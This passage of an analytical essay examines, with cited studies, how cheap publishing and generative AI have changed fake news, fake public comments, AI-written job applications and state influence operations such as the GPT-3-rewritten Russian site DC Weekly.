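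The evidence about the public is much weaker. In January 1943, a few weeks after the Allied governments publicly condemned the extermination of Europe's Jews, Gallup asked Americans whether it was true that two million Jews had been killed. Just under half said it was, and more than a quarter thought it was just a rumour. Gallup did not ask why. Some doubters may have remembered the false atrocity stories of the last war, but others may have found the number unimaginable, distrusted Jewish or Polish sources, or never seen the reports, which many newspapers printed on inside pages. A convincing test would compare people who knew about the corpse factory story with people who did not, but no such survey exists.

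The older lies may have done more harm than they would have if readers had simply trusted each later report a little less. If three unrelated sources each have an even chance of having invented a report, the chance that all three did so is one in eight. But if a reader suspects that a single propaganda office is behind all three, the chance stays at one in two, however many reports arrive. Exposed government propaganda encourages this suspicion, so further true reports do little to remove it.

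In April 1945, Dwight Eisenhower, the Allied commander in western Europe, visited Ohrdruf, a concentration camp that American troops had just captured. He wrote that he went so he could give first-hand evidence if anyone later called the accounts propaganda. Although the army had plenty of film and photographs, he also asked Washington to send members of Congress and newspaper editors to see the camps for themselves.

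## What happened when publishing online became almost free?

Printing made extra copies cheap and radio reached extra listeners at no added cost, but publishers still had to pay for a press and broadcasters for a transmitter. The web removed most of that expense, and social media helped new publishers reach strangers. Allcott and Gentzkow (2017) note in *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election* that by 2016 a user with no track record could sometimes reach as many readers as Fox News or the *New York Times*.

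The web also made it much cheaper to pretend to be a newspaper, since a fake one used to cost about as much to print as a real one. An American company called Disinfomedia owned sites whose addresses imitated those of *USA Today* and the *Washington Post*. The *Denver Guardian*, a site that existed only to publish made-up stories, reported that an FBI agent suspected of leaking Hillary Clinton's emails had died in a murder-suicide. These sites complicate Simon and Altay's point that people judge a video by who published it, because a forger can fake the publisher too.

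Most posts still got little attention. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports that in a collection of posts about the 2024 American election on X (formerly Twitter), the median post appeared on users' screens 17 times and drew no replies, while the top one percent got at least 206 likes each. Trust in social media was also low. In 2016, 34% of American web users had some or a lot of trust in information from social media, compared with 76% for national news organisations and 82% for local ones.

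That trust in local news explains why partisan groups imitate it. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, counted 1,264 sites posing as local news in June 2024, slightly more than the number belonging to real news organisations. Yet fewer than 4% of Americans viewed one in the months around a US election, according to a Stanford study that the Reuters Institute cites in *Are fears about online misinformation in the US election overblown?*

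### News invented for advertising money

Teenagers in Veles, a small town in Macedonia, ran more than 100 sites carrying false news before the 2016 election. Some of their stories favoured Trump and some favoured Clinton, and they earned tens of thousands of dollars from advertising. Paul Horner, an American who had been inventing news for years, wrote mainly pro-Trump stories for profit while claiming to oppose Trump. Others had political motives, including a 24-year-old Romanian who wanted to help Trump and ran the site behind four of the ten most popular false stories on Facebook.

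Like John Bond in 1642, most of these people had no party or office behind them, so cheap publishing again changed who found lying worthwhile. Allcott and Gentzkow attribute their arrival mainly to how easy it had become to set up a site and sell advertising on it. Making up the stories had always been easy. One story that Facebook users shared more than a million times consisted of little more than the claim that Pope Francis had endorsed Trump.

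The cost of writing still matters to this business because so few stories succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one false story in a hundred takes off and earns $400, while the rest earn nothing. The average story then earns $4. If each takes an hour to write, the work is worthwhile for someone who could otherwise earn $3 an hour, but not for someone who could earn $20. A tool that cuts the time to ten minutes reduces the second person's cost to $3.33 a story, which makes the work worthwhile for them too. But because readers' attention is limited, the number of stories might double while the number of successes stays the same. The average story would then earn only $2, so the second person would be better off stopping, while the first, whose cost is now 50 cents a story, would still come out ahead.

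Advertising had helped American newspapers become independent of parties, because advertisers wanted a large and regular readership. Online, advertising also paid people who needed each reader to visit only once. Many false-news sites had disappeared within months of the election, as the newsbooks of the 1640s had, before a reputation for lying could hurt them. Facebook and Google responded by removing false-news sites from their advertising platforms, which made lying less profitable but no harder.

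### How many people saw the false stories?

Allcott and Gentzkow collected 156 false stories from the three months before the election. Facebook users had shared them about 38 million times, and four-fifths of those shares were of stories that favoured Trump. Facebook did not publish how many people had read them, so the researchers estimated this in three ways:

- If each share led to at most 20 visits, the stories received up to 760 million visits, or about three per American adult.
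- Browsing data for the month around the election showed 159 million visits to 65 false-news sites, or 0.64 per adult. The leading news sites had 3 billion.
- In a survey of 1,208 adults, about 15% recalled seeing a typical false headline, but about 14% "recalled" headlines that the researchers had just invented. Scaling up the difference suggests that the average adult saw and remembered 1.14 of the false stories, and the margin of error allows for nearly three.

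Surveys can overstate how many people saw a false story. Judging by the responses to the invented headlines, most of the people who said they remembered a false story had probably never seen it.

Guess, Nyhan and Reifler avoided this problem in *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 U.S. election* (2020) by using software that recorded the browsing of 2,525 Americans in the weeks around the election. They report that 44.3% visited at least one of 490 untrustworthy sites, and that articles on these sites made up 5.9% of the news people read. The fifth of people with the most conservative reading habits made 62% of the visits. The people who read the most ordinary news were also the most likely to visit untrustworthy sites, so visitors to these sites were not cut off from other news.

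In the model where checking took little time or money, readers checked often enough to deter most forgers. In practice, of 111 people who read an article that fact-checkers had refuted, only three read the refutation, although it was free and took just a few minutes.

Exposure to untrustworthy websites then fell. Moore and Dahlke (2023) found that only 26.2% of Americans visited one around the 2020 election, even though their list of sites was more than three times as long as the earlier list. Those visits still totaled 1.5 billion by nearly 68 million people, or about 22 each, according to Stanford University (2023). *Exposure to (AI-Generated) Untrustworthy Websites in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, which used the browsing records of 1,069 adults, found that the share fell again in 2024, when generative AI was already widely available. Some of the decline may reflect a move from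 websites to videos and posts inside apps, which browsing records largely miss.

Evidence from online publishing supports the demand-side argument. Most people who reach unreliable sites through a search engine are looking for them. In one sample from *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, people engaged with an unreliable site in 93% of searches aimed at finding one and in 0.3% of other searches. Health misinformation has a similar audience. *Health misinformation sites are rare online* (2026) reports that 13% of about 1,000 American adults reached a low-credibility health site, and that a tenth of those visitors made more than three-quarters of the visits.

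### Did the false stories change votes?

Allcott and Gentzkow make a rough comparison with television advertising. One extra advertisement changes vote shares by about 0.02 percentage points. If one false story was about as persuasive as one advertisement, all the stories in their collection together changed vote shares by a few hundredths of a percentage point. A startling story might persuade more than an advertisement does, but many of its readers already supported the candidate it helped.

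In the browsing study, Guess and colleagues could rule out only false-news effects of about ten points or more on support for Trump, far larger than any plausible effect. The study therefore can't show that false news had no effect on votes, though people sometimes cite it as evidence of that.

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) gives a tighter estimate. The researchers surveyed 1,496 American users several times during 2016 and collected posts from the accounts those users followed. The Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, ran accounts that impersonated Americans. In the last month of the election campaign, its posts appeared in the average respondent's feed about 4 times a day, compared with 106 posts from national news media and 35 from politicians.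 Strong Republicans received about nine times as many of the Russian posts as Democrats or independents.

Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between these posts and changes in opinions or votes. Their best estimate was a shift of 0.18 points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away to 0.78 points toward him. Even a shift at the upper end would have been too small to decide Wisconsin, which Trump won by 0.77 points, if the posts influenced only Twitter users and those users were spread evenly across the states. About a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so 0.78 points among users is about 0.16 points of the whole electorate. Each voter who switches sides changes the gap between the candidates by two votes, so the gap would change by about a third of a point.

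One percent of respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian accounts. The study is therefore good evidence that the campaign did not sway the election through Twitter, but it provides little evidence of how the same posts would have affected undecided voters if they had seen them.

The best causal evidence comes from an experiment during the 2020 election. For several months, researchers removed about 70% of the posts by untrustworthy sources from participants' Facebook and Instagram feeds. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports no measurable effects on many outcomes the researchers had chosen in advance. It also analyses data on every active American adult on the two platforms and finds that the average user saw relatively little of this material, so removing most of it was unlikely to change much for a typical user.

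### Misleading people with true stories

Outright falsehoods may also be a poor guide to how much people are misled. Allen, Watts and Rand tested this with COVID-19 vaccines, as MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes. In randomised experiments, they measured how 130 headlines affected people's willingness to be vaccinated. They used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 links that circulated widely on Facebook in early 2021, then accounted for how many people had viewed each link.

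Links that fact-checkers flagged as false did more damage per view, but they received only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views, or about one for every 27 of Facebook's 233 million American users. Flagged links reduced vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per user, while unflagged stories that cast doubt on vaccines reduced them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much, according to CIDRAP's *Study*. One *Chicago Tribune* story, about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after vaccination, got more than six times as many views as all the flagged links combined. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who saw the headline on Facebook probably never opened it.

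These estimates are based on what survey respondents said they intended to do after reading a headline, not on whether they were vaccinated. Flagged stories may also have had few views partly because Facebook had begun suppressing suspected false stories after the 2016 election. Without that policy, the gap might have been smaller.

Even so, a gap this large counts against the view that cheap fabrication is the main danger. A misleading headline about a real death requires no fabrication, and its author risks little because every word is true, so cheaper forgery doesn't make such a headline easier or safer to write. Fear of losing readers may stop a newspaper from inventing a death, but it gives the paper much less reason to avoid a true headline that suggests the wrong cause.

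### Fake crowds

China's government used the web to impersonate ordinary citizens. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) estimate that it fabricated about 448 million social media comments a year. People wrote these posts, and observers had long suspected the government of hiring as many as two million people to do it. If that number were right, each person would have written only four or five posts a week.

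Such a post misrepresents who wrote it, so even if it contains no false statement, it can mislead readers about what other citizens think. This matters a great deal in the models where people want to act as others do. The posts mostly avoid arguing with critics. According to Harvard University's *Behind China's viral curtain*, they appear in bursts that look like spontaneous enthusiasm and draw attention away from protests and other collective action.

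Chinese readers knew that the government paid for posts, and they tried to spot them. But the vast majority of the posts they accused of being paid for argued vigorously for the government's side, which posts the government had actually paid for seldom did. Many readers had evidently become more suspicious without getting better at telling paid posts from genuine ones. Suspicion alone is therefore not enough for discernment, the ability to believe true items more than false ones.

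A government that can hire this many writers gains little new ability from software that writes comments, although it may save money. The acceleration claim seems right for such a government but may not hold for smaller or poorer ones. *Citizens Versus the Internet* reports that researchers found disinformation campaigns in 28 countries in 2017 and 70 in 2019. Better detection may explain some of that increase.

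### When cheap publishing spreads the truth

Cheap distribution also helps people who have something true to report. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, studied the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for ordinary web use on a phone. They combined coverage maps with Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. On average, approval of the government fell as coverage spread. The drop occurred only where the internet was uncensored, and was larger where the government censored newspapers and television.

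Much of this drop in approval seems to come from citizens learning the truth. When the Panama Papers (leaked records of offshore companies) and other scandals exposed corruption, people in areas with 3G became more likely to think their government was corrupt. In the few countries with the least corruption, 3G raised approval. If false rumours had been the main cause, approval would probably have fallen there too. In Edmond and Lu's model of social media, better information brings this same gain until distortion becomes easy enough to cancel it.

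Guriev and colleagues also found that as 3G spread in Europe, governing parties lost vote share and anti-establishment populist parties gained it, while other opposition parties gained nothing. Learning that the government was corrupt probably doesn't fully explain this shift, because voters who had learned only that could have turned to any opposition party. Populists may have used social media better, or voters may have stopped trusting established parties altogether.

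### Are votes the right thing to measure?

The 3G study compared whole regions over many years. The studies of false news compared people who saw more of it with people who saw less, in the same country during the same campaign. That comparison can miss changes that affect everyone. If false stories made all voters equally more suspicious of unfamiliar websites, these studies would find no difference between the two groups.

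Signalling theory also predicts a small effect on votes once an audience has adjusted. In the forging example, when forgery cost almost nothing, the audience believed only one forgery in ten. A researcher would have found that forgeries had very little effect, even though the audience was also rejecting nine out of ten genuine items. Small effects could therefore mean that the audience never paid attention to strangers or that it has learned to distrust them. They do count against the fear that cheap lies would sway large numbers of voters.

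Other outcomes are more informative. Dahlke and Hancock tracked the browsing of 1,194 American adults around the 2020 election. *Untrustworthy Website Exposure and Election Beliefs* (2025) reports that visitors to untrustworthy sites were 17.3% more likely to believe that the certified winner had not really won. People who already doubted the result may have sought out those sites, and the Facebook and Instagram experiment gives some reason to suspect they did. But *“Fake news” may have limited effects beyond increasing beliefs in false claims* suggests that belief in a specific falsehood may be easier to change than a vote.

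The share of Republican politicians' social media links that led to untrustworthy sites rose from 5.9% in 2016–18 to 11.3% in 2020–22, while the Democratic share stayed below 1%, according to *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites*. The general public's visits to such sites, however, fell by about two-fifths between the 2016 and 2020 elections. A politician who shares a false story from one of these sites does not have to invent it, and can blame the site if it turns out to be false.

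Eady and colleagues suggest that Russia's campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. The resulting doubts about the 2016 election may have made some people readier to believe claims of fraud in 2020. Similarly, after Tydings lost in Maryland, other senators apparently overestimated the effect of McCarthy's attacks and kept quiet. In both cases people reacted to how effective they believed the deception had been, and a study of the voters who saw the false material would not measure that reaction.

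People can come to believe that online deception is more widespread even as it reaches fewer of them. In April 2025, Verasight's *A slim majority think more Americans visited untrustworthy sites* found that 56% of Americans thought a larger share of the public had visited such sites around the 2024 election than around the 2020 one. Only 8% correctly thought the share had fallen. Readers' trust in an unfamiliar source depends partly on how common they think fakes are, so an honest newcomer could lose credibility even as exposure to fakes declines.

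## What happened to letters and applications once writing them took no effort?

A letter to a politician is informative even when its arguments are weak, because the effort of writing it shows that somebody cared. A letter written for one particular job likewise shows the applicant's interest largely through the effort it took. Legislators' offices and employers leave records of how they respond, whereas nobody measured what readers believed in the 1640s or the 1890s.

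### What a pile of letters tells an official

Officials can learn from letters how many people object to a policy and how strongly they feel. In an invented example, 1,000 residents oppose a new rule, and the time they would each give up to oppose it is worth between $0 and $50, spread evenly. If writing a letter takes $20 worth of time, 600 of them write, and the average writer would have given up $35 worth. If a website reduces the time needed to $1 worth, 980 write, and the average falls to $25.50. The official now has a better count of opponents but can no longer tell someone who would have given up $50 worth of time from someone who would have given up $2 worth.

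An official who knows how little effort a letter takes can give each one less weight. That doesn't help if one person can send letters in other people's names, because then the official doesn't know how many opponents there are.

In 1935, while Congress was debating a bill to break up the holding companies that controlled much of America's electricity supply, Congressman Denis Driscoll received more than 800 telegrams against it from the small town of Warren, Pennsylvania. He became suspicious because so many of the surnames began with letters early in the alphabet. A Senate inquiry traced the telegrams to a utility company, and a young telegraph messenger testified that he had earned three cents for each signature he collected. A telegram was normally a costly signal because the sender paid for it, but here the company paid for all of them, which few other deceivers could have afforded.

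Email later made genuine letters easier to send too. Congress received about 200 million messages in 2004, four times as many as in 1995, according to the Congressional Management Foundation, which advises congressional offices. Half the staff it surveyed believed that campaigns sent identical messages without the knowledge or approval of the constituents named on them. Staff have also told the foundation that personal letters influence them more than form letters do. Resistbot, a more recent service, advertises that people can write and send a letter to a legislator in under two minutes. *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (2023) reports many near-duplicates among Resistbot letters.

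Long before generative AI, congressional offices had begun treating original wording as a sign of effort. Language models, the software behind ChatGPT, can give every letter original wording.

### Twenty-two million comments

American agencies usually have to invite public comments before they make a rule, and anyone can submit a comment online for free. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments as it prepared to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported.

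The broadband industry paid for 8.5 million fake comments through a $4.2 million campaign, or about 49 cents each. It hired marketing firms to recruit supporters with gift cards and prize draws, but nearly all the firms made up the responses, according to the attorney general's report, which Common Dreams' *New York AG Reveals Telecom Giants Funded Secret Campaign* (2021) quotes. The Warren messenger's three cents in 1935 would be worth about 54 cents in 2017 money, so buying false supporters through middlemen cost only slightly less per name than in 1935, though companies no longer had to pay for telegrams.

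On the other side of the dispute, a single college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million comments, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. No student could have paid for that many telegrams, so the lower cost did bring in a new kind of deceiver. But simple software and free online filing were enough to do this several years before ChatGPT.

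Three of the marketing firms later paid $4.4 million in penalties and surrendered profits, according to Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*. That was slightly more than the whole campaign cost, but the FCC had repealed the rules more than three years earlier, and the attorney general's report did not directly name the companies that funded the campaign. The report described many of the comments as "cover" for the repeal, which suggests they helped the FCC justify its decision more than they changed it.

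The fake comments were fairly easy to link because they followed a template with synonyms swapped in. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) warns that comments written by a language model would be harder to recognise as coordinated, and that many agencies assume comments are legitimate.

### Can legislators tell who wrote an email?

The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians* describes a 2020 experiment in which the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators. The emails were about guns, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. Undergraduates wrote half of them, and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the rest. Kreps and Kriner compared the reply rates for the two groups, reasoning that a busy legislator would not answer an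 obviously robotic message.

Legislators responded to AI-written and student-written emails about guns and health care at virtually identical rates, according to Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. On education, the AI-written emails got more replies, though the difference could be due to chance. On the other three issues, legislators answered the students' emails more often, but only by about two percentage points on average.

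Students wrote the human emails for the experiment, so none of the emails came from constituents who had decided to write. The experiment compared fakes written by software with fakes that took more effort to write, and the software's emails got replies nearly as often. It is much weaker evidence about equilibrium, because in 2020 few legislators had any reason to suspect that software had written to them. An office can also reply politely to a letter and then ignore it, so the response rate doesn't measure influence on policy.

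### Comment campaigns in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the board that regulates air quality around Los Angeles voted 7–5 against rules that would have encouraged people to replace gas heaters with electric ones. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten. A consultant had run the opposition campaign through CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform, according to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, Government Technology's reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation.

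Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the agency's staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders and only five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a comment, and three knew nothing about it. Even if those five were a random sample, the true share of false comments could be from about 15% to 95%. CiviClick denies using AI in this campaign and says it contacted more than half a million people, of whom only about 4% would have had to agree. The board also faced pressure from almost 40 local governments that opposed the rules and from a federal prosecutor who had threatened to go to court over any ban or penalty on gas appliances.

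Similar complaints arose elsewhere. Two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents named as senders had not sent them. Ten people in the San Francisco Bay Area denied sending comments submitted in their names. Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation of nearly 12,000 comments supporting a federal rule on retirement accounts, some in the names of dead people. These reports establish that campaigns used people's names without permission, which is no harder without AI. None establishes that a language model wrote the messages.

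A British service uses AI to help residents object to housing projects and automatically sends their comment to every project under review, according to Planning Magazine. The objectors are real and have agreed to object, but a planning officer can't tell whether they care about a particular project.

How much damage such comments do depends on what officials use them for. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, point out that federal law requires agencies to consider the substance of the arguments in comments, but not the number of comments. Regulators say they value comments with data and technical recommendations, according to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026). An agency that really works this way is harmed little when someone submits many fake comments, because it can check a technical argument no matter who wrote it. Elected officials have more reason to count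 letters, since they want to know how people will vote.

Marcum and Paine also show that mass commenting grew long before language models were widely available. The main federal website published about 46,000 comments a year on proposed rules in 2000–07, 279,000 a year in 2008–15 and 1.52 million a year in 2016–25. A few controversial rules attracted most of the comments.

Until September 2026, one person could inflate the public comment total on Regulations.gov without writing additional comments. The form had a field for the number of people a comment represented, and the site added that number, up to 999,999, to the total. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) describes a test that raised one total from 310 to more than a million. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed change to federal grants when the true number was about 164,000.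 The agency that runs the site then removed the field.

Other responses are at an earlier stage. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) reports that California lawmakers asked the state's attorney general to investigate the Los Angeles comments. The air-quality agency has considered a secure portal for comments. In October 2026 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, asked for views on how agencies should process comments. *DOCKET* (2026) reports that one federal office has already used language models to analyse the comments it received.

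*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes using AI to group comments by the issues they raise and to flag near-duplicates from a single source. Ten thousand rewordings of one argument would then count as one argument, which makes sense if rewording takes no effort. But if ten thousand real people sent those comments, grouping them would hide how many people cared about the issue. Checking identities would preserve the count, though each extra step might put off some genuine commenters.

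### What employers paid for a tailored application

Hiring offers a cleaner test, because an employer chooses one applicant, pays for the work and sees the result. On Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short jobs, workers apply with a price and a brief written proposal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, spanning the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They used a language model to score how well each proposal fitted the job, and gave a proposal no credit for tailoring if it was copied almost word for word from another application.

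Before ChatGPT, employers rightly placed a high value on tailored applications. Workers who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored proposals and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The average worker spent only about a minute and a half on each application, so a signal can be informative even when it takes little effort, as long as less committed workers don't bother to send it.

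| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Price cut that helps a worker as much as a more tailored proposal | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Average tailoring score (out of 18) | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Tailoring predicts a five-star result | Yes | No |
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Share of applications from workers never hired on the site | 13% | 21% |

"More tailored" here means scoring one standard deviation higher. The later tailoring figures come from jobs posted after March 2024, when workers had had well over a year to get used to AI.

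Proposal scores varied more than before, but the differences no longer helped employers predict who would do good work. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took less time scored higher. Employers were still willing to pay $14.85 for a quality that no longer predicted good results. They may not have finished adjusting, although the researchers had only 1,659 later hires with which to test whether that quality predicted results, and could have missed a weak link.

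To estimate who lost, Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market without any written signals. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Good workers tended to have higher costs, which put them at a disadvantage when they had to compete on price. Workers as a group were 4% worse off. Employers were slightly better off, because lower wages more than made up for worse hires. The model assumes that employers can learn nothing from proposals, so these results show how much could be at stake, not what has happened since ChatGPT.

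### How employers adjusted

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies a tool that wrote a tailored cover letter with one click, which Freelancer.com released without advance notice in April 2023. Only workers on certain paid plans could use it, and employers could not see who had. The researchers analysed 5.8 million applications over eight months and found that access improved tailoring most for workers who had previously written generic letters.

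The link between a tailored letter and a callback (a private conversation with the employer) weakened by 52%, and the link with a job offer disappeared. Most of the change happened within a month, and it lasted for the rest of the study.

Workers who did not use the tool also lost credit for tailoring. The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for the others. Some of the others may have been written with ChatGPT, but probably not all of them. Employers evidently became more doubtful about tailored letters, even genuine ones. The forging model predicts this recalibration, and these results are some of the clearest evidence of it in any real market.

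Employers also relied more on workers' reputation scores, which reflect past jobs and reviews and which AI could not easily produce. The link between these scores and callbacks grew 22% stronger, which favours established workers over equally good newcomers. Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or completed work. Hiring could still have shifted from better workers to worse ones, but the steady completion rate gives some reason to doubt that the shift was large.

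Experiments help explain why employers discounted everyone's letters. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues asked 137 job-seeking students in the Netherlands to write to one of four large companies and randomly allowed some to use ChatGPT. ChatGPT improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not make recruiters more likely to invite the writers to an interview. Recruiters cared most about motivation and clarity, which it did not improve. The students used GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, so newer models might do better.

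In a second experiment, 401 recruiters did no better than chance at telling which letters ChatGPT had helped with. When the researchers told them which ones, they rated the best human letters more highly and were more likely to invite their writers. Weak and average human letters gained nothing, so proof that a person wrote a letter helps mainly good writers, and bad writers have no reason to provide it.

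AI does not always make writing less informative. Columbia Business School describes an experiment by Bo Cowgill, Pablo Hernández-Lagos and Nataliya Langburd Wright in which more than 1,100 people wrote job applications or business pitches with and without ChatGPT, inside and outside their own fields. ChatGPT reduced evaluators' ability to distinguish experts from non-experts by 4–9%, and evaluators more often asked for references or other checks. But when the writers came from non-English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped experts more than non-experts, and evaluators got better at identifying the experts. In Spence's terms, AI had made a good application easier to write, especially for those who deserved to succeed.

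### Why a legislator is not an employer

A worker who uses AI to write a good letter is usually a real person who wants the job. The hiring evidence therefore applies best to real constituents who use AI to write to officials. It is little help in understanding invented constituents, and less help with a forged photograph or recording, where the audience needs to know whether an event happened rather than how much effort someone made.

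Employers also have better reasons than voters to judge carefully. A bad hire wastes their money and time, and they find out fairly soon, whereas a single voter rarely suffers for believing a false claim. Legislators are somewhere in between. They can lose their seats by misjudging public opinion, but even if they lost, they would not know which letters had misled them.

Experience seems to matter. The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51% among employers who had hired on Freelancer.com before the tool arrived, and by 28.5% among the rest. Many employers use the site only once, but those without earlier experience may have heard about ChatGPT or noticed a sudden run of polished letters. Voters and officials could likewise become more doubtful without ever discovering a particular fake, but nothing would then correct them if they became too doubtful.

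The biggest difference between employers and legislators may be what they can use instead of written text. Freelancer.com displays every worker's record, and employers elsewhere can set a supervised test or offer a short trial. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests hiring someone for the first tenth of a job. A constituent writing to a legislator for the first time has no such record. The legislator's office can give more weight to phone calls, meetings and organisations it already knows, but that favours people with free time and groups with paid staff. A nurse who works nights and writes one careful email about a hospital closure would find it harder to be heard.

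## What have political deceivers done with generative AI?

The broadband industry paid 49 cents for each fake comment on net neutrality, close to the estimated price of a Russian propaganda post. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, used job advertisements and press reports to estimate that writers in Russian propaganda offices earned between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour and produced between 5 and 25 social media posts an hour, which works out at about 44 cents a post. By 2023 a language model could write one for about a cent.

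### What a fake costs to make

Musser assumed that most propagandists would not let a model post unsupervised, so the main calculation includes a person who reads the drafts and throws out the bad ones. If reviewing a draft is a times faster than writing a post, and a share u of the drafts is usable, each usable post costs this many cents:

(44/a + 1) / u

If reviewing a draft is five times faster than writing a post, and three-quarters of the drafts are usable, a post costs about 13 cents. Musser tried many reviewing speeds and found that a model starts to save money, on average, once about a quarter of its drafts are usable. When three-quarters are usable, it cuts the cost of writing by about two-thirds, which saves about $3 million on a campaign of 10 million posts.

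Nearly 12 of those 13 cents pay for the reviewer, and a model reliable enough to need no reviewer would save that amount. The calculation uses three-year-old prices, but that hardly matters, because even a free model would save only about another cent.

These savings apply only to the writing. Musser notes that running a large network of fake accounts often costs more than writing its posts, so the total cost falls by much less than two-thirds.

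Fake voices and videos also became cheap to make. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice asked them not to vote in the primary. The recording took 20 minutes and cost a dollar to make, according to *'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024). The FCC fined the person behind it $6 million. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a human impersonator could have recorded the same message, so AI probably saved the caller a few hundred dollars at most.

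In 2023 a pro-government site in Bangladesh posted a fake news broadcast in which the presenter accused American diplomats of interfering in the country's elections. Ingram's *AI-generated deepfakes are not the problem* cites a *Financial Times* report that the video came from a tool with prices starting at $24 a month. The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* reports that by 2026 American political strategists were describing AI video as a way to save time and money.

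### A Russian site before and after AI

DC Weekly posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. Its operators adopted AI partway through their work, a change researchers can rarely observe. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign*, downloaded almost everything on the site before the BBC exposed it in December 2023. They analysed the 22,889 articles it had published since April of that year.

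The operation used the site to launder more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. One claimed that Volodymyr Zelensky had bought several luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media. The operation also published thousands of other articles under the names of invented journalists to make the site look like a working newspaper.

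Until 20 September 2023 the operators copied these background articles word for word, mainly from The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and RT, a Russian state broadcaster. They changed little except the name of the source. From that day the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles published elsewhere on the same day. The operators also left some of the model's notes in the text, including one that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated the article and another that the article favoured Republicans and showed Biden in a negative light. Evidently nobody had read these articles carefully before they went online, so the operation was already avoiding the cost of the reviewer Musser describes.

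Wack and colleagues report three changes, or absences of change, after the switch:

- Daily output was 2.4 times as high as in the busier part of the earlier period. The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, and including those months would have made the increase look larger.
- The articles covered a wider range of topics. Guns and crime featured much more often, and the increase remained after the researchers allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.
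- The articles were about as persuasive as before. In a survey experiment, 880 American adults read articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after it. Both sets substantially raised agreement with the articles' main claims. The older ones did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

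The dates allow a before-and-after comparison, but there is no similar site that did not adopt AI to compare it with. New staff or a bigger budget in September 2023 could have produced some of the same changes, and the researchers say they cannot rule this out. Their main measure of breadth is also poor, because it averages how many topics each article mixes together. A site that ran one article on each of fifty separate topics would score very low. The site's switch to a broader range of sources is better evidence that its coverage widened.

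The survey used only ten articles from each period, and its margins of error reflect differences between respondents more than between articles. The researchers also paid people to read the articles, whereas the site's operators had to find readers. And human writers at other outlets wrote the older articles. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-3 could rewrite stolen articles without making them noticeably less convincing, but it doesn't show that AI made the propaganda more effective.

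A likely explanation for the increase in output is that the site's operators could now steal from more places. Easier writing can't explain it, because copying an article word for word already took almost no effort. Before the switch, the operators needed articles that already had the right slant, and few sites supplied them. Afterwards, they could have the model add hostility to Ukraine's supporters to a Fox News story, or translate a story from Russian state media. They also used the model to score stories for importance, which probably saved somebody the work of choosing them.

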